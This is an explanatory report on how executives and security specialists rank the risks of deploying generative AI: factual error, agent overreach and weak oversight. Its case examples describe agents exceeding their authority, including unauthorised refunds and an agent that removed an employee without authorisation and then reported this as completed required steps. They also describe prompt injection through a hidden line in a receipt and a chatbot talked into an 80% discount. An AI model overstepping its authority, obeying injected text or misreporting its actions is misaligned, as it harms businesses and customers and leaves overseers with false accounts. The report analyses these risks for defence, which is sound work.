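# Factual Error, Agent Overreach and Weak Oversight: How Organisations Rank the Risks of Deploying Generative AI

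## What companies deploy and the three ways it can fail

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to instructions in ordinary language. The text systems that companies use mostly run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing and uses them to generate replies. Since late 2022, organisations have used these models to draft documents, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out tasks from start to finish. Their three main worries are that the system will state something false, that it will do something it had no authority to do, and that nobody will be able to notice and stop either. Executives and security specialists rank these risks differently, perhaps partly because they have different systems in mind.

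### From explaining refunds to issuing them

Suppose a retailer wants software to deal with refunds. The simplest option is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds using only its model's training and a few lines of standing instructions that the retailer wrote (the system prompt). The chatbot cannot look up an order or move money. It also cannot consult the policy manual, so the refund policy it describes may sound plausible but be wrong.

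With more effort, the retailer can build an assistant that answers from company documents. For each question, a search step finds the relevant passages in the policy manual and order records, and the model receives them along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its purpose is grounding, which means tying the answer to supplied documents that somebody can check. The assistant can now draft an $80 refund for a particular customer, and an employee reads the draft and issues the refund.

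An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools such as databases, email or code execution. A retailer's agent, for example, reads a customer's complaint, finds the order, decides what the customer is owed, pays it and sends a confirmation without a person pressing a button.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than 1 billion dollars in annual revenue, 40% reported scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots are still more common than agents. Across all respondents, 47% reported scaling chatbots across the whole enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

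McKinsey sells advice on AI, two of the survey's authors lead its AI arm, and each respondent decided what counted as "scaling", so the reported levels are uncertain. The gap between large and small organisations is more reliable, because 595 respondents from large organisations and 1,035 from small ones answered the same question.

### The same desk, going wrong

A factual error is an output that states something false or unsupported as if it were true. It is also called inaccuracy, hallucination, confabulation or misinformation. It can happen in all three deployments, though its source and consequences differ.

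The obvious precedent for the chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay 812.02 dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The case is good evidence of who pays for a chatbot's false answer, but because the airline never explained what kind of software it used, the ruling is poor evidence of how language models come to produce such answers. The OECD's *BMW Toronto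 AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a more recent case in which the dealership honoured the mistaken offer.

Company documents help only if they are right. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a customer of the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap who received an email with a typo in it. The email put the new subscription price at 69.50 dollars for 24 rolls, when the company meant 48. The customer queried the increase, the company's AI system confirmed it, and the company took the system offline. An assistant that faithfully grounded its answer in that email would have made the same mistake. (Mitchell calls the system an agent, as the trade often does, although the failure was one of answering.)

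Once the system can make payments, a factual error may never appear in the conversation. For example, the refund agent could misread a purchase date, treat an expired claim as valid and send the money.

Agent overreach occurs when an agent acts beyond its authority, whether through misjudgement, ambiguous instructions or manipulation. Strictly, a chatbot without tools cannot do this, but it can come close by making a promise to a customer. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a British case from 2026, based on a single Reddit post. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until the chatbot generated a code for 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. The shop's system rejected the code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that the law should still hold a business to a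 chatbot's offer if the business led a reasonable customer to believe the chatbot could make it, a principle lawyers call apparent authority. On that view, the chatbot's reply was both a factual error about the shop's prices and an unauthorised offer that might bind the shop.

If the document assistant overreaches, for example by proposing a refund far above the limit, an employee still has to approve the draft. The agent acts without that approval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out separate checks for customer-service agents, covering refunds larger than the customer paid, cancellations the customer never requested or confirmed, skipped identity verification, and manipulation that gets an agent past company policy. An agent still passes if it refuses a customer's request for a cancellation that policy forbids.

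### Able to pay 5,000 dollars, allowed to pay 100

Permission here means what a system is technically able to do with its tools and credentials. Authority means what the organisation has decided the system may do, whether or not the permissions enforce that decision.

Say the retailer connected its refund agent to the payment system with a supervisor's credentials, which allow refunds of up to 5,000 dollars. Under its written instructions, the agent must refer any refund above 100 dollars to a person. A customer demands 5,000 dollars for a cancelled order, and the agent submits the refund. The payment system pays it after confirming that the order exists and that the amount is within the credentials' limit. The agent has exceeded its authority by 4,900 dollars, although no component has malfunctioned.

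The 100-dollar limit existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the actions an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools and credentials, from the agent's authority: "Neither capability nor feasibility, by itself, confers authorization." On this account, instructions about the agent's role can steer its behaviour, but they do not by themselves create an enforced boundary.

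*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) makes the same distinction for individual tools. A "policy-permissive" tool carries out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that company rules forbid. A "self-enforcing" tool checks the rule itself and returns an error. The researchers ran agents with permissive tools through simulated airline customer service. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. The problem persisted with the newer GPT-5.2. When the researchers placed rule checks in front of the tools, the checks blocked at least one request in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those blocks may have been mistaken, since one of the four checks had been very imprecise with the cheaper model. The test also works only if the tasks provoke violations, so these figures are not estimates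 of failure rates in live service. They do show that an operator can read a polite transcript that appears to end successfully, even though the agent has carried out a transaction the company forbids.

The retailer could limit the agent's permission to match its authority by making the payment tool reject anything over 100 dollars. That would stop the 5,000-dollar refund but not fifty refunds of 100 dollars each. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent case for a purchasing agent with a limit of 100 dollars per purchase and 250 dollars per day. Three purchases of 90 dollars each satisfy the first limit but together exceed the second, and a control that inspects one purchase at a time cannot detect this. Three of the paper's four authors give addresses at RunCtrl, a company with an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic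 does not depend on them. The retailer may also never have set a daily total for refunds. In that case, it has not decided what its agent's authority is, and people will argue afterwards about whether the agent exceeded it.

A system's permissions can also change during a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for cases where, by the time a request reaches a tool, the effective permission is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the authority someone granted at the start. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

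Prompt injection is one of several causes of overreach. It is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. For example, a customer might attach a receipt containing a line, in white type on a white page, that directs the agent to approve a full refund. The agent reads the receipt, treats the line as an instruction and pays. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) connects such attacks to an older security problem, the "confused deputy", in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials and so needs none of their own.

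Overreach does not require an attacker. In tests for *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long policy documents, agents followed a plausible, official-sounding instruction instead of the policy that determined whether they should obey it. They also ran the checks a rule required and then acted against the result. Prompt injection can also do harm without overreach, for instance by making a chatbot leak information.

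### Oversight as a condition

Weak oversight is a lack of people, records or controls able to detect, stop and reverse a system's failures. It is an ongoing condition of the organisation, whereas a false answer or an unauthorised refund is a single event with a date, a customer and usually an amount. Weak oversight can last for years without causing harm if the system makes no serious mistakes, but it affects how much damage the other two failures do. If the payment system holds large refunds for an hour and alerts a supervisor, the supervisor stops the mistaken 5,000-dollar refund before it is paid. If nobody checks the refunds until the accounts close at the end of the month, the agent may have repeated the mistake for every customer who phrased a complaint the same way.

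For a chatbot, weak oversight may mean that nobody reads the conversations. In the Air Canada case, the first admission of a problem that the Civil Resolution Tribunal recorded came on 8 February 2023, almost three months after the chat and only after Moffatt had emailed the airline a screenshot. An employee approves every draft the document assistant produces, but this provides very little oversight if the employee approves hundreds a day without opening the orders.

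With an agent, the usual warning signs may be missing. The forbidden transactions that Reddy and colleagues studied, for example, raised no error. A manager also cannot oversee an agent's work by reading only its summaries, because *HANDBOOK.md* found the agent's report of its work to be the least reliable part of the record. In one test, an agent running on GPT-5.5 removed an employee from company systems without authorisation and then summarised this as completing required steps.

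The party best placed to stop a transaction sometimes cannot see the limit a customer has set on an AI agent. Fortune (2026) describes a case in online shopping where a customer's instruction not to buy stays with the company that provides the agent. According to the article, accountability would require, among other things, task-specific limits, a check before each action and records that reveal any later alteration.

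Oversight can be weak even when it requires many approvals. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet) studies a financial firm whose review committees took six months to approve a low-risk agent prototype that involved no sensitive data. Frustrated staff went back to unapproved tools, which the committees could not see.

This makes weak oversight hard to rank against factual error, which causes losses, whereas weak oversight fails to limit them. Incident logs also tend to record the wrong refund but omit the missing alert.

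### What comes with the technology and what the company adds

*Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a January 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom for the Center for Information Systems Research at MIT (MIT CISR), sorts the risks by where they arise. It draws on 62 interviews they conducted in the first half of 2025 with data and technology executives at 41 organisations. Its map starts with six components present in any use of generative AI: the training data, the model, the user's prompt, the system prompt, the output, and how somebody uses the output. Connecting company data adds a component, and so does adding agents with tools.

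The refund desk's model may have been trained on other retailers' terms, or it may invent its own. A vendor's update may change its behaviour with little notice. A mistake in a careless system prompt recurs in every conversation. Polished output makes errors harder to spot before an employee or a customer acts on it. Company data adds its own errors, and a search step can surface files that a user could always open but had no way to find. Agents also introduce what the briefing calls autonomy creep, in which the organisation hands over tasks one at a time and never revisits who supervises the whole.

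The briefing divides these risks into embedded and enacted risks. Embedded risks come with the technology and exist before the organisation decides anything about deployment. The organisation can manage them through vendor choice, contracts and independent evaluation, but it cannot remove them. Enacted risks arise from the organisation's own choices, such as what permissions to grant an agent and whether to require verification before anyone acts on an output.

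Agent overreach and weak oversight are largely enacted risks. The retailer chose the supervisor's credentials, even though it did not build the model. Factual error is partly embedded and partly enacted. The model's tendency to produce falsehoods is embedded, but the decision to let an unchecked answer reach a customer is enacted, so a company that blames the whole problem on the model overlooks the part it controls.

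The map does not rank the risks, and the briefing does not report how many executives raised each one. All the executives came from organisations on the center's data advisory board. Member organisations fund the center, and its patrons include PwC and Cognizant, which sell AI services. The interviews also took place before most of the rise in agent use that Tinkoff and colleagues measured at large companies, so the executives' comments on agents reflect an early stage of use.

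## How executives rank the risks in surveys, 2023 to 2026

Surveys of executives rank the risks, whereas the MIT CISR briefing only groups them. Factual error usually ranks first when McKinsey asks companies about AI in general. Agent overreach appears only in newer surveys, and it has ranked above the closest equivalent to factual error in only one of them, for a single quarter. Weak oversight rarely appears in the rankings, mainly because the firms that write the questionnaires rarely list it as a risk.

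### From ticked boxes to a ranking

For most of these rankings, a research firm lists the risks, each respondent ticks every one that applies, and the firm sorts them by number of ticks. Suppose 100 executives answer, 74 tick inaccuracy and 72 tick cybersecurity. At least 46 of them must have ticked both, and none of them had to say which was worse. A minor risk that nearly every executive ticks can therefore rank above a severe one that only a third tick.

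Survey rankings include only the risks listed as options. Splitting a risk into two narrower options can also lower its rank, because some respondents who would have ticked the broad option will tick only one of the narrower ones.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, uses a more elaborate method for its quarterly ranking of emerging business risks. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery scores the highest impact of 20 emerging risks* describes the edition for the second quarter of 2026. Respondents judged how much damage each of 20 risks could do, how soon it would arrive and how well their own organisation had prepared for it. They ranked AI's ability to discover security flaws as both the most damaging risk and the one their organisations were best prepared for, though Gartner did not test these judgements.

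How executives rank AI risks depends on what the survey asks. Surveys variously ask which risks are relevant to them, which have already caused harm, which they are working to reduce, and which stop them from using AI more widely. For example, the head of customer service at the retailer with the refund desk calls false answers her most relevant risk, because the chatbot talks to customers all day. False answers have also done the most harm, since the chatbot once gave dozens of people the wrong returns deadline. But her company works hardest to reduce the risk of hacking, because it has a security team and nobody whose job is to check the chatbot. And she has not expanded the refund agent because she fears it will pay out money it shouldn't. Her answers are consistent, but depending on the question, a survey could report her company's top AI risk as false answers, hacking or improper refunds.

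### McKinsey's surveys, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the ranking of risks already depended on whether a survey asked which risks were relevant or which ones organisations were working to reduce. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2023* reports answers from 913 people whose organisations used AI. Of these, 56% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk of generative AI, and 53% considered cybersecurity one. But more said their organisations were working to reduce cybersecurity risks (38%) than inaccuracy (32%). This is probably because companies had security teams long before they adopted generative AI, but few had staff to check its output for accuracy.

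McKinsey ran the survey twice in 2024. In February and March, 44% of respondents at organisations using generative AI reported at least one negative consequence from it, most often because of inaccuracy. The July round drew 1,491 respondents in 101 countries. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI*, they were more likely than those surveyed earlier in the year to say that their organisations were managing inaccuracy, cybersecurity and intellectual property infringement, three of the risks that had most often caused harm.

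Large organisations were much more likely than small ones to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, but no more likely to be working on accuracy or explainability (the ability to account for why a system produced a particular output). Large companies already have departments for security and privacy, which may explain the difference.

The July survey also has some of the best early evidence on oversight, though McKinsey treated oversight as a management practice and not as a risk, so the answers can't be used to rank it. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. At organisations using AI, 28% of respondents said that the chief executive oversaw AI governance and 17% said that the board did. On average, two leaders shared the job. These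 answers suggest that oversight was thin at many companies.

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,993 people in June and July 2025. Among the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI, 51% said that it had caused at least one negative consequence in the past year. Inaccuracy was the most common source, at 30% according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*. It was now also the risk that organisations most often tried to reduce, with more than half of respondents saying that theirs were doing so. Explainability was the second most common source of negative consequences, but it was not among the risks that organisations most often tried to reduce.

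The 32% who were tackling inaccuracy in 2023 cannot be compared directly with the majority in 2025, because McKinsey's survey changed in scope. It asked only about generative AI in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it asked about AI of every kind, including older systems such as those that forecast demand or flag fraud. Singla and colleagues therefore compare 2025 with 2022, the previous year in which McKinsey asked about AI overall. Respondents reported managing an average of two AI risks in 2022 and four in 2025.

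The harm figures also depend on how much AI a company uses, so even a careless company will report very little harm if it has barely started. Singla and colleagues separated out "high performers", the roughly 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax and said it had brought significant value. These respondents reported more negative consequences than others, especially from intellectual property infringement and regulatory compliance. Their organisations had also deployed twice as many uses of AI, so there was more that could go wrong.

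### How one firm reports both 8% and 51%

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on a separate survey of a narrower group, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026 and covering about 500 organisations. All respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment decisions. Of these, 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. The two-point gap is too small, in a sample of this size, to rank one risk confidently above the other.

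Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. This result doesn't directly measure concern about agent overreach, because "security and risk concerns" could cover a stolen password, a false answer or an unauthorised refund. Respondents were comparing those concerns with obstacles such as regulation, not comparing different kinds of AI failure.

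For almost every risk in the same survey, more respondents considered it relevant than were working to reduce it, and the gap was especially wide for intellectual property and privacy. McKinsey also scored each organisation's practices on a four-level maturity scale. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, but only about 30% of organisations reached level three in strategy, governance or controls on agents. Organisations that had made somebody clearly accountable for responsible AI averaged up to 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. McKinsey devised this scale and sells advice on such practices, so the absolute scores are somewhat suspect. Its finding that governance and agent controls lag behind data and technology in every region is more useful, because it compares scores on the same scale.

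About 8% of the organisations in the trust survey reported an AI-related incident. A few months earlier, 51% of respondents in McKinsey's other survey had reported a negative consequence. Differences between the surveys probably explain the gap.

The most obvious difference is the wording. "Incident" suggests an event that somebody logged and escalated, while a "negative consequence" could be as minor as a chatbot quoting the wrong delivery date. The 2025 questionnaire also listed 14 kinds of risk, which usually helps people remember more, and respondents had to tick only one to be counted in the 51%.

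The surveys also had different respondents. The larger one reached people at all levels of the organisation, including some who see everyday mistakes, whereas a head of AI governance may hear only about the mistakes that people report.

Some of the harms on the 2025 list hardly resemble incidents. When a bank employee cannot tell a customer why the software declined a loan, poor explainability has had a consequence, but there may be no event to log. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no standardised data for tracking explainability over time, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted.

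Inaccuracy alone accounted for 30% in the 2025 survey, nearly four times the incident figure. The most likely explanation is that false answers often cause some harm without anyone calling them incidents. Neither percentage measures how often AI systems fail, because each company counts once whether it had one false answer or ten thousand.

The 8% figure also undermines McKinsey's finding that confidence in incident response has declined. Among respondents who had experienced incidents, almost 60% rated their organisation's response as satisfactory or worse. But 8% of 500 organisations is only 40, so the finding rests on about two dozen answers. Counting "satisfactory" as a sign of trouble is also odd.

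### Putting unauthorised actions on the form

Agent overreach could not have ranked in McKinsey's 2023 survey. That year's published list of risks included physical safety and political stability but had no entry for an AI system acting without authority. By 2025 the list included "Unauthorized or unintended action".

The new option is close to agent overreach but somewhat broader. For example, a refund agent that crashes halfway through a permitted payment has done something unintended without exceeding its authority. In 2025 the two leading sources of harm were inaccuracy and explainability, not the new option. Overreach had had little chance to cause harm, since only 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling an agent system anywhere, and the figure was no higher than 10% in any single business function.

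Tinkoff and colleagues kept the option in McKinsey's 2026 survey, where it appears in a chart of the risks that organisations are working to mitigate. Their commentary on the chart concerns high performers, who again made up about 6% of respondents and were much more likely than others to report working to reduce unauthorised or unintended actions. In most business functions, high performers were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents, so they may report this work more often simply because they have more agents to worry about.

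The sample had only 92 high performers, against 1,429 other respondents. Even in a random sample, a figure of 50% among 92 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The report calls the difference large, so it may well be real, but its exact size is too uncertain to quote.

The chart covers mitigation, so it does not show whether executives now consider overreach a more relevant risk than factual error, or which of the two did more harm in 2026. A company might work hard on overreach because limiting an agent's permissions is a familiar engineering job, while making a language model truthful is not.

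Tinkoff and colleagues also split cybersecurity, which was a single option in 2025, into two. One covers AI-driven social engineering, such as using AI to trick people into handing over a password. The other covers AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities. Because of this split, a lower figure for either option than the 2025 figure would not show that companies had become less concerned about cybersecurity.

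### What risk managers and insurers rank

Gartner surveys risk managers, auditors and senior executives each quarter about emerging risks. Its release for the first quarter of 2026 defines these as highly uncertain risks whose effects most organisations have not yet substantially felt (Gartner, 2026). By that definition, a problem a company already has, such as a chatbot that misquotes prices every week, is not an emerging risk and falls outside the survey.

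In that quarter, 337 respondents put "information integrity" first. Gartner's definition, quoted by Marks in *AI & Information Integrity Emerge as Top Enterprise Risks*, describes the danger that unreliable public datasets, AI-generated content and politicised data will make accurate information harder to get and lead companies into costly decisions. A retailer planning its stock around a fabricated market report would be an example. This is different from the retailer's own chatbot inventing a refund policy, although the two problems overlap if an assistant draws its answers from bad data.

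Agentic AI came fourth. Gartner's definition of this risk is much closer to agent overreach: agents that make decisions and act in ways that conflict with an organisation's policies, goals, ethical principles or legal requirements. Marks also worries that an agent that works as intended today may have changed by next week.

The order has changed a good deal from quarter to quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 184 executives, who ranked low economic growth first, AI-related information governance second and shadow AI third. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that the company has not approved and struggles to monitor, and it is the leading item in these surveys that comes closest to weak oversight. In the fourth quarter, 367 respondents ranked information integrity second and agentic AI fourth, according to Accounting Times' *Risk leaders concerned about low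 economic growth for second straight quarter* (2026).

Agentic AI moved ahead of information integrity in the second quarter of 2026. In April and May, Gartner (2026) surveyed 316 people, who ranked AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities first. HRD's *What are the top emerging risks for businesses today?* reports that energy supply shocks came second and information integrity dropped to fourth, which left agentic AI third. Gartner's release for that quarter describes agentic AI as systems that "operate beyond organizational oversight". This phrase does not distinguish between an agent exceeding its authority and a company failing to supervise it.

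The lead lasted one quarter. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*, reports that neither item made the top five in Gartner's survey for the third quarter of 2026, which had 308 respondents. Gartner (2026) announced two new entries, AI strategy miscalculation and AI-driven competitive displacement. The first is the risk of basing major decisions on AI benefits that arrive late or fall short, and the second is the risk of losing customers to rivals that use AI better.

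Executives may still have been worried about agents after the risk left the top five. New entries could have displaced it, or it could have left the list of emerging risks because it had already materialised. In the second quarter, respondents also named agentic AI among the five risks with the most business upside. In a separate Gartner survey of board members that Pogorelec cites, 64% said that organisations should take more technology risk to deliver shareholder value.

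The insurer Allianz ranks business risks each year in its Risk Barometer, based on the views of customers, brokers and its own specialists, among others. AI rose from tenth place to second in the 2026 edition. The ranking does not show which worry drove the rise, because its single entry for AI covers everything from false answers to lost jobs.

In a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 risk and assurance leaders, 54% said their organisations recorded AI both as a separate risk and within other entries in their risk registers. The share that recorded it only as a separate risk fell from 36% to 23% in a year. A company might file an AI system's false answer under customer complaints and an unauthorised payment under fraud, and neither would count as an AI risk unless somebody identified and counted them together.

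Deloitte, which sells help with governing autonomous agents, surveyed 3,235 leaders for its 2026 report on AI in business. Only about one in five companies had a mature model for governing such agents. This figure measures readiness for oversight, not how leaders rank weak oversight among the risks.

The table compares these results. For Gartner, it shows information integrity as the nearest match to factual error and agentic AI as the nearest match to overreach.

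| Survey and date | Sample | Question | Factual error | Agent overreach | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2023 | 913 people | Which generative AI risks are relevant? | First, 56% | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| McKinsey, July 2024 | 1,491 people | Which generative AI risks are you managing? | More common than in early 2024 | No place reported | Separate question: 27% review all output |
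| Singla and colleagues, June–July 2025 | 1,753 people at organisations using AI | Which AI risks caused harm in the past year? | First, 30% | Third or lower | Not on the list |
| McKinsey, December 2025–January 2026 | About 500 organisations | Which AI risks are highly relevant? | Level with cybersecurity, 74% | No place reported | No place reported |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,521 people at organisations using AI | Which AI risks are you working to reduce? | On the list | On the list; more common among high performers | Not on the list |
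| Gartner, third quarter 2025 | 184 executives | Which emerging business risks rank highest? | Not in the top three | Not in the top three | Shadow AI third |
| Gartner, fourth quarter 2025 | 367 risk specialists and executives | Same | Second | Fourth | Not in the top five |
| Gartner, first quarter 2026 | 337 risk specialists and executives | Same | First | Fourth | Not in the top five |
| Gartner, second quarter 2026 | 316 risk specialists and executives | Same | Fourth | Third | Not in the top five |
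| Gartner, third quarter 2026 | 308 risk specialists and executives | Same | Not in the top five | Not in the top five | Not in the top five |
| Allianz, 2026 | More than 3,000 risk specialists | Which business risks matter most? | Part of "AI", second | Part of "AI", second | Part of "AI", second |
| Deloitte, 2026 | 3,235 leaders | How mature is your governance of agents? | Different question | Different question | About one in five mature |

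### Has overreach overtaken factual error?

McKinsey's trust report says companies must now deal with AI systems that do the wrong thing as well as systems that say the wrong thing. On that account, overreach adds to the worry about factual error, whereas in the popular account companies used to worry about what AI said and now worry about what it does. CX Today makes a similar point to McKinsey's, though less carefully. It quotes Abhijit Verekar, the head of a consultancy, on the move "from chatbots that talk to agents that do", and argues that errors can now become actions.

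Gartner's second-quarter ranking is the best evidence for the stronger claim, but it is weak. Agentic AI overtook information integrity, but that category mostly covers falsehoods that reach a company from outside. Executives could have become less worried about misleading public data while remaining just as worried about their own chatbots. The order also lasted only three months before both items left the top five.

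Executives seem to trust agents less than they trust other AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in decisions at their organisations. Only 66% said they trusted agentic AI, compared with about three-quarters who trusted generative AI more broadly.

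That gap is evidence of unease, but it does not show the reason for it. An executive may distrust the refund agent because it might exceed its authority or because it might act on a factual error. Factual errors can do more damage when a system has the power to act, so a company could become much more nervous about agents without worrying any less about factual errors.

Comparing the two risks properly requires asking the same people the same question about each. McKinsey's 2025 survey made this comparison for harm, and inaccuracy ranked higher. Large organisations have since increased their use of agents, so the result may be out of date. In the trust survey six months later, however, inaccuracy was still at 74%, tied with cybersecurity at the top of the relevance ranking.

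The survey evidence suggests that overreach has become a recognised risk since 2023, and that the companies using agents most are the most likely to be working on it. It does not support the claim that executives now rank overreach above factual error.

McKinsey may already hold the data for a better test of whether companies' priorities changed or it surveyed different companies. The same 552 people completed the survey in 2025 and 2026, and Tinkoff and colleagues used this group to check that a change in the sample had not distorted their findings on jobs. Both questionnaires listed inaccuracy and unauthorised action among the risks that companies might be working to reduce, so McKinsey could compare the group's answers on those two risks across the two years.

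## How security specialists rank the risks

Security specialists rank agent overreach above factual error, the opposite of what executives usually tell McKinsey. Their best-known ranking is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. In the August 2026 edition, excessive agency ranked third and misinformation seventh. That order mostly reflects the specialists' opinions. When OWASP sorted recorded incidents for the same edition, misinformation ranked near the top.

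### What a place on the list means

OWASP has published ranked lists of security risks in web software since 2003, and in 2023 it added one for applications built on language models. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and recommends defences. The order comes mainly from a vote by hundreds of practitioners, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project has a wider following of more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn (OWASP, 2026).

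Specialists' jobs probably affect how they vote. The security team has to respond if somebody extracts customers' addresses from the retailer's chatbot, while customer service handles the complaints if the chatbot misquotes the returns deadline. The security team could therefore rank misinformation low without believing that it is rare or does little harm.

Some of the people behind the list also sell protection against the risks it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. The project's sponsors include other security vendors. A company that sells controls for agents benefits when excessive agency moves up the list, though there is no sign that these vendors influenced the vote.

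The list ranks risks against each other, so a risk can fall without becoming less dangerous. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another program without checking that it is safe, fell from fifth to tenth in 2026 even though OWASP had widened the entry. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

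OWASP's lists have no legal force. But auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan's *owasp llm top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tests for AI agents. A change in the order can therefore cause practical trouble. In a supplier's contract, "LLM06" meant excessive agency under the 2025 edition, but the code now refers to unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of expensive computing.

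### Excessive agency and misinformation since 2023

Respan traces the entries through all three editions. The table shows five of them.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation ("overreliance" in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Improper output handling ("insecure output handling" in 2023) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

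Excessive agency's first rise may have been partly due to a reorganisation of the list. In the 2023 list, insecure plugin design had its own entry in seventh place, just above excessive agency. The 2025 edition, which OWASP dated November 2024, dropped that entry and divided its contents between excessive agency and supply chain risks.

The rise to third is harder to explain that way. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT services company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry in 2026 and concludes that a risk already known to specialists had begun to show up in practice. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another vendor, gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation. He said that when the list began, most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, whereas by 2026 many could remember earlier work, use other software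 and complete long tasks.

The entry for factual error has changed in meaning as well as rank. The 2023 edition called it overreliance, which meant that people trusted a model's output too much. The 2025 edition renamed it misinformation and moved the emphasis from the user's behaviour to the output. According to Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the 2026 edition treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than carelessness by users. It now covers credible but wrong output that misleads an automated process or an agent, as well as a person.

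Renaming the overreliance entry "misinformation" also removed the entry closest to weak oversight. An employee who approves refund drafts without reading them is clearly overrelying on the system, but the misinformation entry covers this only if a draft is wrong. In the current list, oversight appears mostly as a remedy, such as human approval for risky actions, or as part of the explanation of excessive agency. It appears in much the same way in McKinsey's questionnaires.

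### Adding incidents to the vote

Earlier editions relied on the vote alone. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, programs that assign text to categories, to sort the records. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, were left out, which could distort the results if some kinds of failure tend to produce vaguer reports than others.

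OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one quarter. The project's leaders said that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' judgement. They wanted a weighting under which the record could move an entry where it differed sharply from the vote, but could not change the list wholesale.

Patel describes the incident data as showing what has caused real-world harm, but that description fits only some of the records. A harm database lists events that have already hurt someone. A vulnerability database lists software flaws, which researchers often find before anybody exploits them.

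The mix of databases matters especially for misinformation. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong returns deadline has no obvious flaw for a vulnerability database to list, so most records of false answers probably came from the harm database. If OWASP had collected records from the two kinds of database in different proportions, misinformation could have ranked much higher or lower.

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the record, the widest disagreement on the list. The project's leaders think voters underestimate what happens when software acts on a model's output. In that case, they say, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). Invicti, which sells security testing, gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, which an engineer then spends three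 hours investigating.

Misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh is poor evidence that specialists have become more worried about it. They still voted it near the bottom, and the change of method could explain the whole rise.

With excessive agency, by contrast, the vote and the record agree. If both rank a risk third, its weighted average is three whatever the weights, so the record could have helped excessive agency only by pulling other risks down. Respan attributes the size of the climb to this agreement, but most of it must have come from voters who ranked the risk higher than before. The record is some evidence that they were right.

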